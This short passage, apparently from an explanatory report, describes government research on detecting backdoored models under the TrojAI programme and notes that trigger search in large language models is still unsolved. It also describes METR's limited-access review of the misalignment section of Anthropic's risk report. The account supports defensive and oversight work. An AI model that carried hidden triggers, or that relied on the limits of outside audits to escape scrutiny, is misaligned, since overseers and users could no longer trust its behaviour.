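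Government work on detection has mostly been research. The TrojAI programme tested its teams' detectors on hidden sets of models it had built for the purpose. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved problem, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search for triggers. They recommend that organisations combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's provenance, filtering during use and continuous monitoring.

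Outside auditors have sometimes had much less access than a trace requires. When METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it relied solely on the company's own document and had no activations to examine. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.
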